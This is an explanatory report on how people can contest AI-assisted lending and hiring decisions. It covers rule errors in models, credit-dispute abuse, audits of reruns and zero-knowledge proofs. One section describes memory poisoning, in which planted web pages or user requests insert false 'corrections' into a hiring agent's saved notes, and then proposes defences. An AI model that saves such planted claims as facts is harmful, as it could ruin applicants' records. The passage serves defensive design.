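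Fixed rules also protect against mistakes that rerunning a model would miss. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected eligible cases in 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law. They ran those 7 another ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. By April, the model offered under the same name got most of them right. An applicant who asked for reruns in March would have received the same wrong refusal every time. If she had corrected a fact and asked again in April, she might have credited her correction for a new outcome that came from a change in the model.

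Simpson and colleagues' own rule engine got all 225 scenarios in the benchmark right, as expected, since the same formal rules defined the right answers. It was also more accurate than three leading models on 949 cases from an outside legal benchmark. They sell the engine and acknowledge that it doesn't remove uncertainty. A language model drafts the rules, and a mistake in them would affect every applicant until someone found it. But people can read and test written rules before using them.

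### Errors that the formula can't remove

Extraction is a weak point of every design here. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of software that extracts established facts from criminal court opinions, reports that language models occasionally invented text. Checking each extract against the original removed the invented text. This check would not catch a correctly copied conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, or a fact the model left out. Reliability also varies by type of fact. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), language models did better than an older method on complicated terms but worse on simple ones such as the currency.

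An applicant who can see the list of facts can point out a missing one if she knows it matters, but she will find it harder to notice what the system never looked for. If the hiring agent stopped collecting references when it found Ana Silva's supposed fraud conviction, removing the conviction gives an exact result for a file that still lacks the remaining references. The company would have to replay the collection step to get them.

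The strengths that a model assigns to arguments are a further problem for systems based on them. If the model had rated the unpaid judgment at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the applicant would have scored 0.55 and got the loan with the false judgment still on file. The model might also rate the same kind of judgment differently for another applicant. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks, found that even the best models it tested have substantial room for improvement in judging the quality of arguments.

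*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of setting argument strengths. Asking the model for its confidence was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 tests. In one test, accuracy was 66 percent with this method and 46 percent with another, which is worse than guessing. The researchers used small models and ran each test once.

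Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that the agent that writes an argument in their system also sets its strength. They suggest a written scoring guide and a separate assessor. A lender could instead fix one strength for each kind of fact, such as 0.8 for any unpaid judgment, but the result would be very close to a scorecard. For ordinary loans, a scorecard seems better because the lender can check its weights against past repayments. Arguments are more useful for evidence that a scorecard has no category for, such as the handwritten drafts of a student accused of cheating, though someone still has to decide how strong the drafts are.

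Supporters of argumentation reply that people can correct these errors because they can see them. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) argues that the explanations are faithful by definition and that the ability to contest them reduces the risk from invented evidence. The explanations are faithful in the sense that the listed arguments and the formula produce the decision, whereas LIME only approximates a decision made by a separate model. But the list doesn't explain why the model wrote those arguments or chose those strengths, and an ordinary model given the same file might have refused for a reason that isn't on the list.

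Removing an argument shows how the original decision would have changed only if the lender used the arguments to make it. If an ordinary language model made the decision and the lender drew up the arguments afterwards, the result shows what the argument-based system would do, not what the original model would have done. A lender therefore has to adopt the argument-based system before it makes the decisions that people may contest.

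It is also uncertain whether people would find the errors in practice. Vasileiou and colleagues favour the approach but leave open how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system.

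## How can each side check that the other is honest?

A company can check a claimed correction against its source, and an applicant can check a rerun if the company committed to a model and a file beforehand, but neither check is complete. Filters meant to stop mass filing also block people with true complaints, and nobody seems to know what share of disputes are false. Cryptographic proofs can show that a company ran the model it committed to, but they are very slow for large language models.

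### Disputes about debts that are real

A borrower who missed payments still has a reason to dispute the record of them, because the credit bureau must delete any disputed entry it cannot verify in time. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) defines credit washing as disputing accurate negative entries as errors or identity theft until the bureau deletes them.

Identity theft claims are especially useful for this. Once someone submits an identity theft report, the FCRA gives the bureau four business days to block the disputed information. The bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), complains that credit repair companies encourage people to file false reports. In August 2026, a federal court temporarily halted the credit repair company Credit Glory at the FTC's request. The FTC (2026) accuses it of filing or encouraging identity theft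 reports for customers who were not victims. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Obtains Court Order Halting Credit Glory Operations*, the agency alleges that the scheme took nearly $200 million from consumers.

The CFPB believes that similar abuse has overwhelmed its complaint system and delays legitimate complaints. In June 2026, it reported that credit reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It attributed the growth partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that file on a person's behalf, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

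The agency had already begun to change its website in February and announced further changes in June. The last column of this table draws mainly on objections from the National Consumer Law Center (2026).

| Change | Status in June 2026 | Honest people it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notices telling people to dispute with the bureau first and wait 45 days | In force | Someone who could not get the bureau to accept a dispute |
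| Verification of an email address and a mobile phone number | In force for online accounts | Someone without a phone of her own |
| Helpers must disclose their role | In force | A resident of a shelter that keeps its clients confidential |
| Bureaus may return a complaint if there was no earlier dispute | Under consideration | Someone whose dispute the bureau failed to record |
| Bureaus may return a complaint that looks abusive | Under consideration | Someone with dozens of a stranger's accounts in her file |

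Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) notes that the CFPB did not specify how it would identify abuse. Judging abuse by the number of complaints would be risky, because one mixed-up file can justify complaints about three bureaus and many lenders.

The U.S. Code already lets a bureau end an investigation if it reasonably determines that a dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the consumer supplied too little information. The bureau must tell her within five business days, give its reasons and identify the information it needs. A furnisher can similarly reject a dispute that a consumer sends it directly, including one that repeats an earlier dispute it has properly handled. But Compliance Alliance's *Investigating Frivolous Disputes* says that, under the CFPB's reading of the law, a furnisher can't reject a dispute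 that a bureau forwards.

### The case against filtering the filers

The National Consumer Law Center argues that the CFPB's notices misstate the law. Consumers gain certain rights by disputing with a bureau first, but the statute that created the CFPB's complaint system does not require them to. Many complaints also concern problems that a dispute can't fix. In 2024, 30 percent of complaints were about improper use of a credit report, such as a company obtaining it without a valid reason. In 2025, almost 16,000 people complained about difficulty submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone.

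The bureaus' trade association also asked the CFPB to limit complaints from a single internet address or phone number. The CFPB's June announcement included neither limit. The National Consumer Law Center objects that 22 percent of households have no home broadband, so people in those households may need to file from a library, school or shelter. In poorer households, several adults may share one phone.

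Using a helper is not a sign of fraud either. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the law governing the complaint system defines a consumer as a person or "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one. An adult may complain for an elderly parent, for instance. The definition doesn't settle whether an AI tool can be such an agent, but someone who has a chatbot draft her letter and sends it herself is presumably still filing her own complaint.

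### What share of claims are false?

Nobody appears to have checked a random sample of these complaints against the underlying accounts. The available figures measure what companies suspect or how people write, not whether the disputed facts are true.

In 2025, companies returned 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, about 8 percent of those they received. They returned another 63,200, or 1 percent, because an unauthorised third party was involved. One credit bureau made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns. Many people complain about all three bureaus at once, so the other two should have seen much of the same fraud. The fraud total therefore probably reflects that one bureau's criteria more than the true rate of fraud.

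The National Consumer Law Center prefers a figure from 2024, when companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. This figure also counts suspicions, and it doesn't measure how many complaints were false, since consumers can file false complaints themselves and unauthorised third parties can file true ones.

McKenna, who writes about fraud, used an AI model to compare 3.8 million complaint texts published by the CFPB. He found that 43 percent were identical to at least one other text except for details such as dates and amounts. For 2025, the share was 59 percent. Some matches come from one person complaining about several credit bureaus. But among the longer texts, 39 percent belonged to groups of near-copies from at least three states and three dates, which one person's repeat filings can't explain.

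McKenna acknowledges that shared wording does not make a claim false. Two of the most copied letters are the FTC's sample dispute letter with "dispute" changed to "delete". The bureaus use templates too, and the CFPB found that they had sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times.

McKenna also found that 46 percent of complaints in these groups ended in non-monetary relief, such as a changed credit report, compared with 21 percent of the others, and concluded that the strategy works. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the three bureaus were the target of 90 percent of the templated complaints but only 40 percent of the rest, and such relief is much more common in credit reporting. In 2025, companies gave it in 40 percent of credit reporting complaints and 5 percent of bank account complaints.

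Searching for copied text will also become less useful as software rewrites each letter. In one group of 9,617 identity theft complaints, 9,345 had unique wording. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB plans to stop publishing complaint texts, which will make this analysis harder for outsiders to repeat.

The effect of any filter depends heavily on the share of disputes that are false, which is unknown. Suppose a filter stops 80 percent of false disputes and 10 percent of true ones. If 60 of every 100 disputes are false, it stops 48 false disputes and 4 true ones. If only 10 are false, it stops 8 false disputes and 9 true ones.

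It therefore seems better to check the claim itself than to judge it by who sent it or how it is written. If someone paid an account from her own bank for two years and then reports it as identity theft, the payments are good evidence against her, whoever wrote the letter. If the original application lists a stranger's address, the claim may be right even if the letter was copied. Such checks take longer than a text filter, but a bureau could reserve them for disputes whose evidence conflicts.

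### Who may correct an agent's memory?

False corrections are an even more direct problem for an AI agent that saves notes from what it reads. Suppose an applicant who was convicted of fraud posts a web page saying that the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name. If the hiring agent saves this as a fact, it replaces a true record with a false one. Someone who wanted to harm Ana Silva, the applicant with no conviction, could plant a "correction" saying that the conviction is hers.

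In 2025, Dong and colleagues showed that an ordinary user could plant false records in an agent's memory just by sending it requests. The company therefore needs to control what enters the memory and log how the agent uses it.

A sensible first defence is to decide in advance who may change each kind of fact:

| Fact | Who may dispute it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's phone number | Applicant | Applicant, after proving her identity |
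| Dates of a former job | Applicant or former employer | Former employer, or a reviewer who has seen payslips |
| Whether a conviction exists | Applicant | Court |
| Whether a court record concerns this applicant | Applicant | Reviewer who has compared the identifying details |

The table doesn't list emails or web pages. The agent can read them and ask for a review, but it should save their contents only as claims, with the source attached. The table includes reviewers because, if only the source could change a fact, the system would have the same weakness as credit disputes, in which the furnisher judges its own records.

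Digital signatures make it easier to check who issued a record. A court could sign a document by attaching a number computed from the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. This stops an applicant from forging a court's letter, but it doesn't make the contents true, since a debt collector can sign a record of a false debt. A record of a conviction also keeps its valid signature after a court overturns the conviction, so the company must check whether the court has withdrawn the record.

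Confirmation by a second source helps if the two sources are independent. If each is wrong in 5 percent of cases, both will be wrong in only 0.25 percent, compared with 5 percent if the second merely copied the first. Two background check companies that bought the same court data should therefore count as one source. Requiring two sources for every correction would be unfair to honest people who have only one document, so the company could reserve the rule for changes where a mistake would do serious harm.

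Some false corrections will still get through, so the company should be able to undo them. It can add each change to a log, with the time, the evidence and the person who approved it, instead of overwriting the old fact. If a correction proves false, the company restores the earlier fact and uses its dependency records to recheck later notes.

The log itself needs protection from the company's own staff. One method stores a fingerprint with each entry, a short number computed from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

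fingerprintᵢ = H(fingerprintᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function, chosen so that finding two different inputs with the same result is practically impossible. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. The company could recalculate them all, so an outsider, such as an auditor, has to keep a recent one for comparison. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection.

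### Why companies limit what-if questions

Each answer to a what-if question reveals something about the model. Suppose the invented lender from the start of this report returns a score for any number of late payments. The score is 720 for zero late payments and 680 for one, and those two answers are enough to work out the whole formula.

If a score is a weighted sum of d facts plus a constant, d + 1 well-chosen questions are enough to work out every weight. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used this and related methods to copy models behind the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Copying a complicated model takes many more questions, so limiting how many can be asked offers some protection.

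Privacy is a second reason for a cap. Answers can reveal information about the people whose data trained the model, and Huang and Grote note that the methods for preventing this work only if the number of questions is limited. The standard method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer. A number called ε measures how much an answer can reveal about any one person, and in the simplest analysis the amounts add up:

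total privacy loss = number of questions × ε

If the total budget is 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the lender can answer ten questions. It can add more noise so that each answer uses less of the budget, but then an applicant whose true estimate is 0.52 might be told 0.48, which is on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold. The final recomputation should therefore have no noise.

Huang and Grote accept that any cap on questions makes a person less likely to find what she needs. They suggest weighing privacy against usefulness according to what is at stake, which would presumably allow more questions about a mortgage than about a shop's discount. They also suggest giving people a short list of the facts that most affect the model's decisions on average, so that they waste fewer questions.

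For disputed facts, a lender could set the cap on questions at one more than the number of disputed entries, which is enough if each correction can only help the applicant. But a credit repair firm could pool its clients' questions, and 10,000 clients who each dispute five entries would give it 60,000. To reveal less, the lender could answer only "approve" or "refuse" instead of giving a score. Or an auditor with access to the model could ask as many questions as needed and tell each person only the results that concern her dispute.

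### Was there really a rerun?

Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it corrected her file, ran the decision again and still refused her. She can't tell whether it reran the decision at all. It might have used a different model, left the false fact in the file, or run the agent five times and kept the one refusal. The lender may not even know which model it used, since a provider can change a model without changing its name.

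The simplest safeguard is a receipt that the lender issues with the original decision. It contains fingerprints of the model's weights, the software and settings, the applicant's file and the result. If the lender later produces a different model or file, the fingerprints won't match. If someone could guess the contents, as with a short file, the lender should add a long random number before computing the fingerprint and reveal that number during a dispute.

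Such a receipt is called a commitment. It takes almost no work to produce, but a lender that rents its model needs the provider to supply the fingerprint of the weights. It also proves only what the lender promised to use, so a dishonest lender could commit to one model and run another.

The two sides can also prevent the lender from choosing a lucky or unlucky random seed:

1. The lender picks a secret random number and gives the applicant its fingerprint.
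2. The applicant sends a random number of her own.
3. The lender reveals its number, and the sum of the two becomes the seed for the rerun.

The lender can't change its number after seeing hers, and she can't choose hers to suit a number she doesn't know. In 1981, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a similar way to toss a coin by telephone. The lender could still stop at step 3 if it expected a bad result, so the rules should count stopping there as a failure to defend the refusal.

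### Letting an auditor repeat the run

An independent auditor can detect a faked rerun by repeating it. The lender gives the auditor the model under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor checks the model against the receipt, then runs it with the corrected fact on separate machines.

Rounding can make the results differ slightly even if everyone is honest. *DiFR* (2025) allows for this by having the auditor use the same random seed and check whether each token is one that the promised model could plausibly have chosen. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had secretly used a heavily compressed version of the model.

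One audited run costs about as much as the original, though comparing 50 runs of each version costs 100 times as much. To save money, an auditor might repeat only a random sample of a lender's reruns. If the lender faked a share f of them and the auditor repeats k, then for a large group:

chance of catching at least one fake = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 percent of reruns are faked, auditing a random sample of 60 gives about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake. This should discourage routine cheating, but it does little for an applicant whose own rerun isn't in the sample. An applicant who is still refused after her file is corrected should be able to request an audit of her own case.

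The developer of a valuable commercial model may refuse to hand over its weights, since a leak would be expensive. It could let the auditor work inside its data centre, but the auditor would then depend on the developer's machines. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they ran, with a modest loss of speed. However, researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated such protections, and the company under suspicion usually has that access.

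### Proving the result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof would let the applicant check a rerun without an auditor and without seeing the model. The lender would prove that the model with a given fingerprint produces a given result from a given file. The applicant would need to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the lender.

To produce the proof, the lender's software turns every step of the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers. It then proves that all the equations hold while keeping the weights hidden. The check can be much faster than the calculation because a few random tests can expose a wrong answer. For example, suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether:

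A(Br) = Cr

If the numbers in r come from a large enough range, a wrong C will almost certainly fail this test. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the test needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than the ordinary method. Zero-knowledge systems use related tests, with extra steps that hide A, B and C.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. Three published systems, zkGPT, zkPyTorch and zkLLM, give an idea of the cost:

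| System | Largest language model in the comparison | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | Under 25 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | About 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one pass through the model |

The hardware differed, so the times are not directly comparable. The zkLLM proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes and takes seconds to check. These results are from 2024 and 2025, and proving probably takes less computation now, but a model with 13 billion parameters is far smaller than leading commercial models. At 150 seconds per token, proving an agent's run of 20,000 tokens would take about 35 days. Using more machines would shorten that time but not reduce the total computation.

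Converting the model's numbers to whole numbers also changes them slightly. If approval and refusal are almost equally likely, the version in the proof might produce a different decision from the original. To avoid this, the lender would have to use the whole-number version for its ordinary decisions too.

For now, proofs are much more practical for decisions that end in a fixed formula. The invented lender could quickly prove that it applied its committed formula to a corrected count of late payments, while revealing only whether the applicant was approved. If a language model counted the payments, the proof would not cover that step. The proof would also be valid if the lender left a stranger's late payment in the file and wrongly refused the applicant again, so the applicant still has to see the file that the proof refers to.
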